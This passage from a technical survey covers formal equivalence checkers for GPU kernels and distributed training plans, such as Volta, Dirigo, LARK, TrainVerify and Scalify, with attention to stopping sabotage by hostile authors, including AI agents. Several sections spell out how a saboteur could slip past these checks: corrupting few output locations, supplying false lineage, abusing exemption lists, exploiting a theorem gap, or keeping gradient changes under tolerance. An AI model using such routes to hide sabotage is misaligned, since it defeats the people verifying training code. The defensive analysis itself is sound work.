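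The argument works only if each thread uses the same memory locations in the same order regardless of the data. Volta therefore requires the number of threads, the tensor sizes, the memory addresses and the outcome of every branch to be known in advance. It checks these conditions itself and stops with an error if a kernel breaks them, so a hostile author cannot break them undetected.

This kind of equivalence checking can handle most of the heavy arithmetic in training, because a matrix multiplication performs the same steps whatever numbers the matrices contain. It can't handle sorting or kernels that select the k largest values, because their steps depend on how the values compare. Mixture-of-experts models use these selection kernels to decide which parts of the network process each token.

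### What Volta proved and what it leaves out

Besides the four kernels by language models, Volta has checked kernels written by people and compilers. Seven came from a tutorial that speeds up a matrix multiplication in successive versions, from 1% to 95% of the performance of NVIDIA's own library. Three were FlashAttention kernels, which Volta compared with a plain version of attention, and three were matrix multiplications from a compiler called TileLang. These 13 kernels all passed. Producing and comparing the formulas took less than three minutes for every pair.

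Volta found races in three of the seven kernels in a popular NVIDIA tutorial on adding up an array, and took less than a millisecond to find each one. The three kernels rely on the threads of a warp staying in step without a barrier, which NVIDIA's software once ensured but no longer guarantees. Volta also found races in five kernels from two open-source projects, and reported none after the developers fixed them.

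A general-purpose SMT solver could not have done all of this. Driscoll and colleagues gave the same formulas to Z3, one of the most widely used. It handled all 18 comparisons without exponentials but returned no answer for any of the three FlashAttention kernels. When they added the rule e^x · e^y = e^(x + y), Z3 ran for over five minutes instead of three seconds and still returned no answer. It did succeed on three further FlashAttention pairs, which ignore later tokens, but symbolic execution had already produced identical formulas for both kernels in each pair.

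Volta doesn't support square roots, and many training kernels need them. RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a language model at a steady size, computes

yᵢ = xᵢ / √(mean of x² + ε)

Layer normalization also divides by a square root, as does Adam, a standard optimizer. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and in simplified form its update is

new θ = θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

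Judging from the list of operations it supports, Volta as published could check the simple update rule θ − η · g but not Adam's, and it could check attention but not the normalization steps around it. Attention does divide by a square root, but the number under the root is fixed, so Volta can treat the result as a constant.

Driscoll and colleagues compared only the first block of each kernel, which is probably the most useful gap for a hostile author. They assumed that the other blocks behave the same way, which is reasonable when the author is honest. But a kernel's code can read the number of the block it is running in and behave differently depending on that number, so the check would have missed a defect that appears only in other blocks. In principle this is easy to fix, because Volta can check the blocks one by one. The tutorial's 4,096 × 4,096 matrix multiplication has 4,096 blocks,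 each computing a 64 × 64 tile. At about 135 seconds per block, checking them all would take one processor core 6.4 days. With enough memory, 128 cores could do it in a little over an hour.

Volta also needs the reference program to be a GPU kernel that divides the work into the same blocks. That excludes a common optimization, in which one kernel replaces several PyTorch operations. When Vu and Tan ran Volta on their 82 bugs, it detected 9. RACER can handle whole kernels, sequences of kernels and several kinds of memory operation that Volta can't, which probably explains much of the difference.

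### One output location, every input

Differential testing picks an input and checks the whole output. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, do the reverse. Their checker, Dirigo, picks one location in the output and asks whether the two programs agree there for every possible input. With f as the reference program, g as the changed one and ℓ as a location, full equivalence means

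for all ℓ, for all x: f(x)[ℓ] = g(x)[ℓ]

A test compares the two versions on one input x at every output location ℓ, while a Dirigo query compares them at one location for all inputs. Fixing the location makes the problem much smaller. Dirigo records the operations each version performs as it runs, then traces back through them from the chosen location to find the inputs that can affect it. It builds a formula for each version and passes both to an SMT solver.

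A single kernel can launch over two million threads, so running each one separately would take too long. Dirigo treats the thread and block numbers as variables too, so one symbolic run covers many threads. It splits a run only where a branch depends on those numbers. The median kernel needed three runs.

Biberstein and colleagues tried Dirigo on 6,988 AI-written programs from a public collection by the company Sakana AI. Each one speeds up a KernelBench task of three to six operations, and each had passed KernelBench's test. Dirigo found that 600 of them (8.6%) were wrong.

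One of the 600 shows how a serious error can survive random testing. The task ends by adding up 64 numbers, applying a function called GELU and adding a constant. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The AI-written kernel adds the numbers in pairs, which should reduce 64 partial sums to 32, then 16, and so on. But the first loop stops one step early, so the final stage reads only 32 of the 64 sums and leaves the rest out of the total.

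The test's random inputs make nearly all of the 64 numbers negative, because each is the smallest of 16 values. If the 64 numbers average −0.2, the correct total is −12.8 and the faulty one is −6.4. GELU turns both into almost zero, so the outputs agree. If the numbers average 0.1, the totals are 6.4 and 3.2. GELU barely changes these, so the faulty output is half the correct one.

The two programs' outputs differ by more than the tolerance only when the faulty total is above about −2.7. In 400,000 sampled output locations, Biberstein and colleagues never saw a total above −3.7, and the largest difference between the outputs was 0.0005. More tests of the same kind would hardly have helped. Dirigo needs to check only one location to find the bug, because the bug affects every location. In real training the model's weights keep changing, so values that never occur in the test might become common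 later. A kernel like this could therefore work at the start of a run and fail partway through, though this is an inference.

Dirigo found 374 of the 600 faults during symbolic execution. Most were races and other errors in how threads share data, and the rest were memory errors. It found the other 226 by comparing formulas, and confirmed each by running both programs on a counterexample. NVIDIA's own tool for finding memory errors and races gave a warning for 295 of the 600 programs, but for only three of those 226. That makes sense, because a kernel can compute the wrong result without a memory error or race.

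The 8.6% is not a general error rate for AI-written kernels, because the collection contains many near-copies and 135 of the faults come from three tasks. The collection also dates from 2025, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

### What Dirigo left undecided

| Outcome | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 600 | 8.6% |
| No difference at the locations checked | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| Out of time | 1,175 | 16.8% |
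| Unsupported | 1,872 | 26.8% |

The 3,341 programs in the second row passed at five or more output locations each, which is far from a full check because an output can have millions of locations. In longer runs, Biberstein and colleagues checked every output location of 1,646 programs and proved them all correct, assuming exact arithmetic. The unsupported programs either depend on their data in ways that Dirigo can't handle or use GPU features that the prototype doesn't support, such as barriers for a single warp.

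In 221 cases, the solver reported a difference that Dirigo could not reproduce on the real programs. Dirigo doesn't count these as bugs, since the cause could be a gap in its model of the GPU. A check against sabotage should reject such a program until someone explains the difference.

A company that accepted only programs with a proof for every location would have accepted 1,646 of the 6,988, or 24%, close to Alive2's 22% on compiler changes. Unlike with an undecided compiler change, though, the company loses little except speed when it rejects a kernel, because the slow reference program still works and an AI agent can try again with a version that is easier to check.

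### Defects at only a few locations

Dirigo's quick mode assumes that the bugs likely to arise in tensor programs need rare inputs to trigger them but show up at many output locations. Biberstein and colleagues call this the output-space hypothesis, and they tested it on the 226 faults that Dirigo had found by comparing formulas. All but 13 appeared at every location they sampled, and the first location exposed 218.

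The result is not fully independent, because all 226 are bugs that Dirigo had found, mostly by checking a few locations. Dirigo would probably have missed a bug that affected one location in a million, and missing such bugs would make the sample look better than it should. The two rarest bugs affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of locations. Dirigo found them only because it checks suspicious places first, such as the edges of a tensor and one location for each branch in the code. It found one after 32 locations and the other after 1,289, while checking in simple order had still not found them after 668 and 9,083 locations, respectively.

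The hypothesis is still plausible for accidental bugs. All threads run the same code, so a wrong loop bound or formula usually makes all their results wrong.

But a saboteur can choose how many locations to affect. If one location in a million is wrong, 1,000 random checks would find it only about 0.1% of the time. A partial check therefore has the same weakness as random test inputs, and against a hostile author it loses much of the benefit of covering every input. Checking suspicious places first helps, because code that treats a few locations differently often needs a separate branch. But an author who knows the search order could look for a special case that the search doesn't prioritise. All of this is inference, since none of the 6,988 programs came from an author trying to hide a defect.

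Keeping a defect small also limits the harm. One slightly wrong entry among millions may have no effect on training. It could matter more where each entry has a fixed meaning, as in the last layer of a language model, which has one output for every possible token.

Checking every location removes the problem, but the time required varies widely. Biberstein and colleagues estimate that, with 40 processor threads, Dirigo could finish the full check within an hour for 58% of the programs in which it found no bug. The slowest would take 61,440 hours, or about seven years. Where they ran the full check, their estimates had a median error of 3%.

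Most of that work is repetitive, because thousands of locations have the same formula with different variable names. RACER groups output locations that behave alike, proves one from each group, and then verifies that renaming the variables turns that proof into a proof for each of the others. This looks better for security than sampling because, provided that the renaming step is sound, it leaves no location unchecked.

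### Proofs by language models

Several newer systems have language models write the proof as well as the kernel. As with chains of rewrites, this is safe as long as a separate program checks every step.

Chatterjee and colleagues' ProofWright was an early attempt to verify AI-written GPU kernels. A language model wrote kernels for the 100 single-operation tasks in KernelBench, and AI agents then added notes to the code specifying which thread may use which memory. A verifier called VerCors checked the notes and proved 74 of the 100 kernels free of races and memory errors, taking about three minutes per kernel on average. Another 17 failed because the solver behind VerCors was unstable, so small, irrelevant changes to a program could decide whether a proof succeeded. For the other nine, the agents never found the right notes.

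ProofWright proved only 14 of the 100 kernels equivalent to their PyTorch programs. These were simple cases, in which each thread computes one output by itself. It could not prove equivalence for any kernel that combines results across threads, such as a sum or an average.

Even those 14 proofs depend on a translation that no program verifies. After proving a mathematical formula equivalent to the PyTorch program, ProofWright uses a language model to turn the formula into a condition that VerCors can check against the kernel. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the formula and the condition by hand, but one example in the paper contains a mismatch. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the proved formula for it is (x + |x|) / 2. The printed condition and kernel instead use x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 rather than 2 when x = 2. This may just be a typing error in the paper.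 Either way, a verifier would accept that kernel because it matches the incorrect condition.

*Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026) avoids this problem by using ordinary software to translate both programs into formulas for Z3. On the same set of KernelBench tasks, the checker proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent. It also confirmed bugs in two kernels that had passed numerical tests, including a shortened constant whose effect was about a hundred times smaller than a typical tolerance. The number of proofs is still low largely because the checker only handles kernels without loops.

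LARK, from Zhang and colleagues in November 2026, goes much further. Fixed software translates the kernel into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. AI agents then prove that the kernel has no races and computes the same thing as the PyTorch program. The proof covers every block because it treats the block number as a variable. LARK also supports square roots. On 12 single-operation tasks from the KernelCraft benchmark, the language model GLM 5.3 completed the proofs for 10 kernels written in NVIDIA's low-level PTX language, including RMSNorm and layer normalization. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 completed the proofs for all five kernels that combine several operations, including FlashAttention.

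GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens for each PTX kernel it proved. That is a lot for a kernel that someone will replace next week, but probably little for one that will run through months of training. Once a proof exists, anyone can recheck it in Lean without the agents.

Zhang and colleagues also made 42 small harmful changes to verified kernels, such as using a wrong operator or removing a barrier, and LARK rejected all of them. A tool that rejected everything would get the same score, so the number of good kernels LARK accepts matters more. LARK proved nine of ten kernels from widely used AI software, though it needed small rewrites first, and most of the proofs are about versions that differ slightly from the originals. It rejected the tenth because one thread reads a value while another is writing it. This race is harmless because the kernel then discards the value, but LARK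 rejects all kernels with races.

Unlike the other checkers, LARK does not check for writes outside the tensors that a kernel is supposed to use, because its model gives the GPU unlimited memory. A kernel could produce the right output, overwrite something else and still receive a certificate. Anyone using LARK against hostile code would need a separate proof of memory safety, such as the one VerCors gives.

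Like Volta and Dirigo, LARK treats arithmetic as exact. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) identifies AI-written kernels that pass ordinary tests and checks that assume exact arithmetic but give wrong results. LARK also rejects kernels that use bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, or the asynchronous copies that the fastest recent kernels depend on.

None of LARK's 17 benchmark tasks computes a gradient or updates a model's parameters. The methods should carry over, because gradients and optimizer updates use the same kinds of arithmetic, but this is an inference.

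## Checking the training step across many machines

Even if a company proves every kernel correct, it could still train the wrong model, because there may be errors in the code that divides each training step across thousands of GPUs and combines their results. Several tools now check this code against a reference program that describes the same step on a single machine.

### How thousands of GPUs share one step

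Large training runs usually combine three ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, the cluster holds many copies of the model, and each copy processes a different share of the batch. The copies then average their gradients so that they all make the same update.

Tensor parallelism splits a single operation across GPUs. Suppose the model has to multiply (1, 2, 3, 4) by (5, 6, 7, 8) entry by entry and add up the products, which gives 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70. One GPU can take the first two pairs and get 17 while another takes the last two and gets 53. The GPUs then need an all-reduce, which adds up the values from a group of GPUs and gives each of them the total.

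In pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs holds some of the model's layers, and data passes from one group to the next. The software splits each batch into micro-batches so that the groups can work at the same time. It adds up the gradients from all the micro-batches, a step called gradient accumulation, before the optimizer updates the parameters.

A plan for training Llama 3 405B, Meta's language model with 405 billion parameters, might use 64 copies of the model, each split into 16 groups of layers, with 8 GPUs per group. That makes 64 × 16 × 8 = 8,192 GPUs.

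### Why the errors are often silent

If the code leaves out the all-reduce in the example above, one GPU carries on with 17 and the other with 53. Both are ordinary numbers, so nothing crashes. In *TrainVerify*, Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) counted 79 bugs specific to parallel training in the records of three frameworks. They warn that such errors can go unnoticed until weeks into a run.

Watching the loss doesn't reliably reveal errors in the training step, because harmless changes move it too. *AutoParallel* (2026), which describes a planner for parallel training, includes a 1,000-step test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Dividing the work among the GPUs differently, with the same data and starting point, changed the loss by an average of 0.82% over the last 100 steps, because the GPUs added numbers in a different order and so rounded them differently. An error with a smaller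 effect would be hard to tell from rounding.

Mistakes in averaging are especially easy to miss. Take two micro-batches, one with 2 tokens that each have a loss of 4 and one with 8 tokens that each have a loss of 1. The correct loss is the average over all ten tokens:

(2 · 4 + 8 · 1) / 10 = 1.6

If the code averages each micro-batch first and then averages the two results, it gets

(4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5

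The correct version gives every token a weight of 1/10. The faulty version gives 1/4 to each token in the short micro-batch and 1/16 to each token in the long one. The loss still falls during training, but the model learns more from short micro-batches than it should. If both micro-batches had five tokens, the two versions would give the same weights, so a test on batches of equal length would not reveal the fault.

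In October 2024, Hugging Face fixed an error of this kind in Transformers, its widely used library of language models. During gradient accumulation, the library had averaged the loss over each micro-batch separately instead of over all the tokens.

Lu and colleagues describe a related bug in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's framework for training large models. When C GPUs shared one long document, the code multiplied the loss by C to cancel a later division. One setting replaced that division with a division by the number of tokens but left the multiplication in place, so the gradients were C times too large. Users and developers took ten days to find the cause, and people had filed more than five reports about the same code in the year before the fix. The Adam optimizer can hide much of such an error because it divides by a measure of the gradients' recent size, so doubling every gradient barely changes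 the update.

These bugs were apparently accidents. A saboteur could use the same kind of error to change which texts the model learns most from, though this is an inference.

### Comparing two graphs of the same step

Lu and colleagues built TrainVerify to check the execution plan, which assigns every operation in a training step to a GPU, before the run starts. The plans come from nnScaler, a framework that works out automatically how to divide a model. The reference program is the same model as it would run on one GPU with unlimited memory. TrainVerify compares the two in six steps:

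1. Build a data-flow graph of the step on one GPU and another of the step on the whole cluster. Both include the predictions, the gradients and the update.
2. Record how the cluster splits each tensor.
3. Replace the numbers in both graphs with variables.
4. Cut the graphs into matching stages.
5. Shrink the tensors in each stage.
6. Ask an SMT solver for an input on which the two versions of a stage give different results.

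The record of how the cluster splits tensors, called lineage, connects the two graphs. If a tensor t has two pieces, t₁ and t₂, they may be full copies of t, halves that join to make t, or partial results with t = t₁ + t₂. In the example above, 17 and 53 are partial results that add up to 70. The plan is equivalent to the reference if, for every input, the pieces of each tensor recombine into the tensor that the reference computes.

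TrainVerify checks each stage separately to keep the formulas short, because a formula for a whole model is so long that the solver often fails on even a single output entry. For each stage, it assumes that the inputs match and proves that the outputs do too. Each stage's outputs are inputs to later stages, so if every stage passes, the whole step matches. No check needs another stage's result, so TrainVerify can check stages at the same time, and it rejects the plan if any stage fails. On a small plan, this approach reduced the total time from over 90 seconds to under 18.

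A hostile author could supply false lineage. False lineage for a tensor in the middle of the graph would do no harm, because the stage that produces the tensor would fail its check. But TrainVerify assumes the lineage of the model's inputs is correct, and it uses the lineage of the final outputs to define what counts as a match, so a false entry in either place could lead it to prove the wrong claim. This suggests that someone other than the code's author should control those entries.

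### When a small tensor can stand for a large one

Even one stage can contain millions of variables, which is too many for a solver. But most of them are repetition. In a matrix product C = A · B, every entry follows the same formula,

cᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ · bₖⱼ

and only the row of A and the column of B change. A product of two 2 × 2 matrices uses the same formula as a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, with 4 output entries instead of almost 17 million.

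TrainVerify looks for the smallest tensor sizes that are still compatible with each other and keep each operation meaningful. For example, the sum over k must have at least two terms, or the check would never test the addition. The number of GPUs and layers stays the same as in the real plan, so the check can still detect an error on a single GPU out of 8,192.

A theorem justifies the smaller sizes. Write f for a stage of the reference and g for the distributed version, and suppose that each output entry has the form

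f(x)[i] = θ(x[τ(i)])

where i is a position in the output, τ(i) lists the input positions that this entry depends on, and θ is the formula that combines them. The distributed version g has the same form, with its own θ and τ. The theorem has these premises:

- Within each program, θ is the same at every position.
- Each input position in τ(i) is an affine function of i, such as 2i + 1, so it moves by a fixed amount whenever i increases by one.
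- For every input x, f and g agree at all output positions whose coordinates are 0 or 1. In a matrix, these are the four entries in the top-left corner.

It concludes that f(x) = g(x) for every x, at every position and for tensors of any size. Two points determine a straight line, so if both programs read the same inputs at positions 0 and 1 and always move in fixed steps, they should read the same inputs everywhere. A separate theorem covers operations such as sums, where the order and grouping of the terms don't matter. If two such operations agree on two numbers, they agree on any longer list.

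### Premises that hold for ordinary code

The solver proves only that f and g agree in the corner. Lu and colleagues support the other two premises by observing that the usual layers of a language model satisfy them.

Suppose the reference program copies a list, and the changed program also copies it but sets entry 1,000 to zero. The two agree at positions 0 and 1, so a check on a list of length two would pass. The theorem doesn't apply, because the changed program treats one position differently, but the check can't detect this because the shortened list has no entry 1,000.

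In practice, TrainVerify gets some protection from supporting only about 40 operators, most of which are standard ones with known formulas. A matrix product, for example, uses the same formula at every position, so it can't single one out. But some supported operators do treat positions differently, such as the masks that stop a language model from looking at later tokens. Lu and colleagues wrote special rules for masks, table look-ups and choosing the largest values. Slicing and joining are also exceptions, because they could separate one part of a tensor from the rest.

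A person has to write a symbolic version of each new operator and a rule for shrinking it. Lu and colleagues needed 32 hours for their 40 operators. If an AI agent wrote both a new operator and its rule, a false rule could hide a special case. This is an inference, but it gives a reason to prove the premise for each operator instead of assuming it. One way is to use proofs that cover all positions at once, as TensorRight does.

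The theorem itself also has a gap. In an earlier version of the paper, Lu and colleagues required f and g to agree at only one position. That is too weak, because a program that copies a list and one that repeats its first entry everywhere agree at position 0. The published version requires agreement at every corner position, but even this isn't enough. Let f add entries 2i and 2i + 1 of a list, and let g add entries 3i and i + 1:

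| Position i | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₀ + x₁ | x₀ + x₁ |
| 1 | x₂ + x₃ | x₃ + x₂ |
| 2 | x₄ + x₅ | x₆ + x₃ |

These programs satisfy all the premises as stated, yet they differ at every position from 2 onwards. The proof works only if the entries of f and g pair up in the same way at each position, but here the pairing swaps between positions 0 and 1. Checking position 2 as well would expose the difference.

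No common layer reads its inputs like this, so the gap probably doesn't affect any plan that TrainVerify has verified. It may not be possible to write such a program with TrainVerify's operators. But a hostile author could search for a way to do it, so a checker meant to stop sabotage would need a corrected theorem.

Tracing a program records the operations from one run, so the resulting graph represents other runs only if the program's choice of operations never depends on the data. Biberstein and colleagues require this of the programs that Dirigo checks, and argue that it adds no burden because code written for machine-learning compilers already satisfies it. A hostile author has a reason to break the rule, so the checker should enforce it, as Volta does for kernels.

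### What TrainVerify found and what it leaves out

Lu and colleagues verified plans for six models. Verification took 0.2 hours for Llama 3 8B on 512 GPUs, 8 hours for Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and 9 hours for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs. In their earlier version, which used a different machine, they reported times between 0.5 and 47 hours. Verification time increases with the number of layers and GPUs but barely depends on the size of the tensors. Nine hours is short compared with a training run of several weeks, but it would slow down agents that revise a plan many times a day.

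To test whether TrainVerify catches real errors, Lu and colleagues recreated 14 known bugs from the three frameworks in a plan for eight GPUs. TrainVerify detected all 14, each within a minute. The result should carry over to most sabotage of the same kind, such as a missing all-reduce or a wrong group of GPUs, because the proof covers every input and doesn't depend on why the error is there. This is an inference, and it holds only for errors that appear in the plan.

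TrainVerify also exposed three new classes of faulty plan in nnScaler. In one, the plan divided a text between GPUs but not the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. With eight tokens on two GPUs, the second GPU would give tokens 4 to 7 the positions 0 to 3.

Another class involved tensors that the plan used but never produced. The code generated from these plans happened to work, which shows that the plan and the running code can differ. TrainVerify takes the distributed graph from nnScaler's plan and doesn't trace the code that nnScaler generates from it. So sabotage in the code generator, or a later edit to its output, would escape the check. nnScaler also produces the single-GPU graph, and if it dropped the same operation from both graphs, they would still match. Both gaps are inferred from the design.

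Other parts of the training step are outside the check. TrainVerify assumes that the kernels and communication libraries are correct. It leaves out buffers, the memory where GPUs keep gradients and parameters between operations, so it would miss code that updates the buffers for only some of the parameters. It also represents the optimizer as a simple local update, so a certificate shows that the GPUs compute the right gradients, but not that Adam's formula uses them correctly. The code that computes the overall size of the gradient is outside nnScaler's graph. Lu and colleagues added an equivalent version by hand, so the proof covers their version and not the code that runs.

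When the loss is averaged by token, the graph has to treat the number of tokens that count towards the loss in each micro-batch as a variable. This number depends on the data, and the faulty formula above is correct whenever every micro-batch has the same number. If a graph fixed equal counts, a solver would find no difference between the faulty formula and the correct one.

Some plans differ from the reference on purpose. DeepSeek-V3 has many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. To reduce traffic between machines, its training code chooses those few from only some of the machines. A user can add this approximation to a list that TrainVerify allows, and TrainVerify then replaces it with the exact version before checking, so the certificate describes a plan that never runs. Anyone who can add to the list can exempt their own change from the proof, which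 suggests that the author of a change shouldn't control it.

### Merging the graphs instead of solving formulas

*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster tool called Scalify. Scalify puts the single-device graph and the distributed graph into one e-graph and applies rewrite rules to both. The graphs are equivalent if their outputs end up in the same group of equal expressions.

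Many of the rules track how a tensor on the cluster relates to its counterpart in the reference. One rule covers multiplying two tensors split along the axis being summed, which gives partial results, like 17 and 53 in the earlier example. Another covers the all-reduce, which turns partial results into the complete value, 70. If the all-reduce is missing, the next operation receives a partial result where the reference has a complete one. No rule covers that mismatch, so Scalify stops and reports the line of source code.

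Rearranged tensors are harder to compare, because two arrangements can have the same shape but different contents. For example, transposing a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) gives the rows (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Reading the original numbers in order and refilling a three-by-two matrix gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). A mix-up like this in one of Amazon's frameworks affected the output of attention without causing an error message. Scalify tells such arrangements apart by giving each axis a symbol and following the symbols through every rearrangement.

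Large models also repeat the same layer many times, so Scalify fingerprints each layer in both versions and reuses the earlier result when a fingerprint recurs. Without splitting the graph into layers, Scalify ran out of resources even on an 8-billion-parameter model.

| | TrainVerify | Scalify |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the 405-billion-parameter Llama | 8 hours | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| Checking computer | 32 cores, 1.34 TB of memory | 6 cores, 16 GB of memory |
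| Size of the cluster | 8,192 GPUs | 32 Amazon Neuron cores |
| Graph checked | Full training step | Inference only |
| Reproduced bugs detected | 14 of 14 | 17 of 19 |
| Report on failure | Input that exposes the difference | Line of source code |

Scalify's check was about 180 times as fast, but it covered much less. Its graphs contained no gradients or optimizer, and it doesn't yet support pipeline parallelism. Zulkifli and colleagues expect the method to work on training graphs too, and say they used inference graphs because their software exports only those. Until someone tests this, Scalify's results are limited evidence about training. *LongStraw* (2026), which describes a system for training on very long texts, warns that GPUs can jointly compute a correct prediction and still each end up with a different gradient. Each GPU's optimizer could then run correctly while the copies of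 the model drift apart.

Scalify needs less information from the framework than TrainVerify does. TrainVerify requires a detailed record of how the plan splits tensors throughout the graph, which many frameworks discard. Scalify starts from how the inputs are split, gets most of this from the compiler, and derives the rest.

A counterexample from TrainVerify proves that a stage differs. Scalify may stop only because it lacks a rule, but it points to a source line, which is easier for a developer to act on. Scalify detected 17 bugs, identifying the exact instruction in ten cases and the faulty function or data structure in the rest. It missed two others, which arose outside the graph. It also found five previously unknown bugs in Amazon's frameworks, including one in which the two versions used different numerical precision. TrainVerify would miss a difference in precision alone because it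 treats all numbers as exact.

If the code's author were hostile, much would depend on Scalify's rules and fingerprints. The rules come from 25 hand-written templates, which together with support for the necessary operators take up about 6,500 lines of code. Zulkifli and colleagues describe the rules as sound, but a mistake in one could make Scalify accept a wrong graph. If a fingerprint left out some detail of a layer, Scalify could also reuse an unaltered layer's result for one that had been changed. These risks are inferences, and fairly simple remedies would be to prove the rules by machine and to compare the full layers before reusing a result.

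### Frameworks with hand-written communication

TrainVerify can't check Megatron-LM directly, because engineers write its communication into the training code and there is no separate plan. Lu and colleagues suggest tracing the code to recover a graph, then adding the missing lineage by hand or automatically. Zulkifli and colleagues think moderate effort would be enough to adapt Scalify.

A newer tool, Emerge, compares versions of the same model that different teams wrote separately. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, used it on versions from Hugging Face and from vLLM, a system for running models quickly. Emerge creates its own rewrite rules by running both versions, finding intermediate results that match to within about 1%, and proposing a rule to explain each match. An SMT solver checks the rule if it can, and otherwise Emerge tests it on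 random inputs. The tool found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones that developers confirmed. However, it covers only inference, not training, and the random tests could accept a false rule if a kernel misbehaves only on rare inputs. Zhan and colleagues weren't trying to stop hostile authors, so that last point is also inferred.

Tools that check training in hand-written frameworks mostly compare numbers from real runs. *TTrace* (2025) tests Megatron-LM this way and estimates how much difference rounding should cause. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a training system that runs one step in two modes and checks that the gradients agree, though its developers say this does not completely prove equivalence. They also report a correlation above 0.999997 between the system's losses and a baseline's over 1,000 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because doubling all of the system's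 losses would not change the correlation.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader set of checks that Amazon uses in production. In September and October 2026, the team applied them to five newly released models on three frameworks, including Megatron-SWIFT, and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. One check recomputes the loss as an average over all the tokens that count towards it, across GPUs and micro-batches, so it should catch the averaging error described above.

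Another check runs one training step in the framework and again in the model's original code on an ordinary processor. For each group of layers, it computes the relative difference between the gradient g and the reference gradient g_ref:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The group fails if s is more than four times the normal noise, which Wen and colleagues measure by repeating the run and by changing the numerical precision. If the noise is 1%, a change of up to 4% passes. An accidental error may well exceed that, but a saboteur could keep a change below it and push the gradient in the same direction at every step. To save time, the check uses only the first layers of the model, chosen to include every type of layer, so it would miss a change that affects only a later layer. Plumbline also runs the full model, but mainly to check that training follows its recipe and stays stable, and a small change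 might not disturb either. These points about sabotage are inferences, since Wen and colleagues looked for accidental faults.

Plumbline does have one safeguard that would suit a hostile setting. AI agents choose which checks to run and look for the causes of failures, but they can't change the rules for passing. A human reviewer approves their plans, and a check that doesn't finish never counts as a pass.

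## Rounding, tolerances and what counts as the same result

Most of these checkers treat arithmetic as exact. Computers round almost every result, and two correct versions of a program often round differently, so anyone who compares them has to decide how much difference to allow. Allowing no difference rules out most fast code, but a saboteur can hide a change within any difference that is allowed.

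### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million (10⁸), neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so the computer can't store 10⁸ + 1 and rounds it to 10⁸. As a result,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

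1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers, but in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a similar test, in which adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different answers, all very close to the exact sum of zero.

Almost every fast kernel reorders sums. One thread needs 4,095 successive additions to sum 4,096 numbers. Many threads working together can finish in 12 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding those results in pairs, and so on. Driscoll and colleagues write that this reordering is why an optimized kernel almost never matches its reference program bit for bit.

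### Four standards of sameness

| Standard | What it accepts | What it wrongly rejects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Changes that leave every output bit the same | Most fast kernels | Often slower code |
| Real-number equivalence | Anything correct in exact arithmetic, however badly it rounds | Deliberate approximations | A proof for each change |
| Proved error bound | Programs whose worst possible error is under a limit | Good programs with a bad worst case | A harder proof, and limits on the inputs |
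| Tolerance on samples | Anything close enough on the inputs tested | Correct programs that round very differently | A few test runs |

A checker can prove that two kernels give identical bits without running them. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads compiled kernels and works out, for each output, which numbers the kernel adds and in what order. It ignores swaps such as a + b for b + a, which never change the result, and accepts two kernels if everything else matches. In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 kernels, every pair it accepted gave the same bits on real hardware.

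For matrix multiplication, this standard was less restrictive than it sounds. The checker correctly put all 6,304 versions of one matrix multiplication into a single group, because they differed only in settings that affect speed. It did much worse on FlashAttention. It sorted 2,720 versions into 2,655 groups although their outputs fell into only 266, so it would reject many pairs whose outputs agree.

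Real-number equivalence allows any reordering but can reject deliberate approximations. GELU, for example, has an exact formula and an approximate one that takes less compute and gives nearly the same values. Dirigo lets users list the approximations they accept, and Biberstein and colleagues accepted this one in their own tests. As with TrainVerify's list of exceptions, the code's author shouldn't control that list.

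A tolerance can also reject correct code. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix with 2,048 rows by another matrix, then repeated the calculation with only the first row. The results for that row differed by up to 1,669, though neither calculation contained a mistake. Each output was the sum of 4,096 products, some as large as a million, and the positive and negative products partly cancelled. A tolerance of 0.01 would have rejected these results, and a tolerance of 2,000, which would have accepted them, would be useless for most kernels. Biberstein and colleagues cite work on KernelBench showing that no single absolute or relative tolerance separates acceptable approximations from numerical errors.

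### What exact arithmetic hides

The 16-bit format bfloat16, or bf16, keeps 8 significant binary digits. Just above 1, its numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.008. Suppose a weight (one of the model's parameters) starts at 1 and training adds 0.001 to it a thousand times. The weight would end at 2 in exact arithmetic, but in bfloat16 it stays at 1 because 1.001 rounds back to 1 every time.

With ordinary rounding, the same thing happens to any update smaller than about 0.2% of the weight, and training updates are often that small. Engineers therefore usually keep the weights in 32 bits and make a bfloat16 copy for the matrix multiplications.

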